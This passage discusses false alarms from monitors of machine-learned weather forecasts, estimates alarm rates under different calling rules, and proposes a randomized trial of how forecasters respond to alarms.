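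Frequent alarms take up time and can teach people to ignore them. Many alarms from ECMWF's older observation checker, for example, required no action. Suppose a centre makes four forecasts a day and has 20 monitors, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of its forecasts fail, it will have nearly 1,450 false alarms a year, or about four a day, and only about 15 failures a year to find.

A centre can reduce unnecessary calls by calling a forecaster only when two alarms sound together. In the earlier example, the centre would make about four unnecessary calls a year and catch seven failures if the two alarms were independent. If their correlation were 0.5, it would make about 38 unnecessary calls and catch eight failures. Operators could deal with technical faults without calling a forecaster, and software could record weaker signals for developers to study.

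No published study appears to have tested how forecasters respond to alarms about machine-learned forecasts. A centre could test this by showing the alarms only on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the accuracy of the weather warnings issued on those shifts with that of warnings issued on the other shifts.
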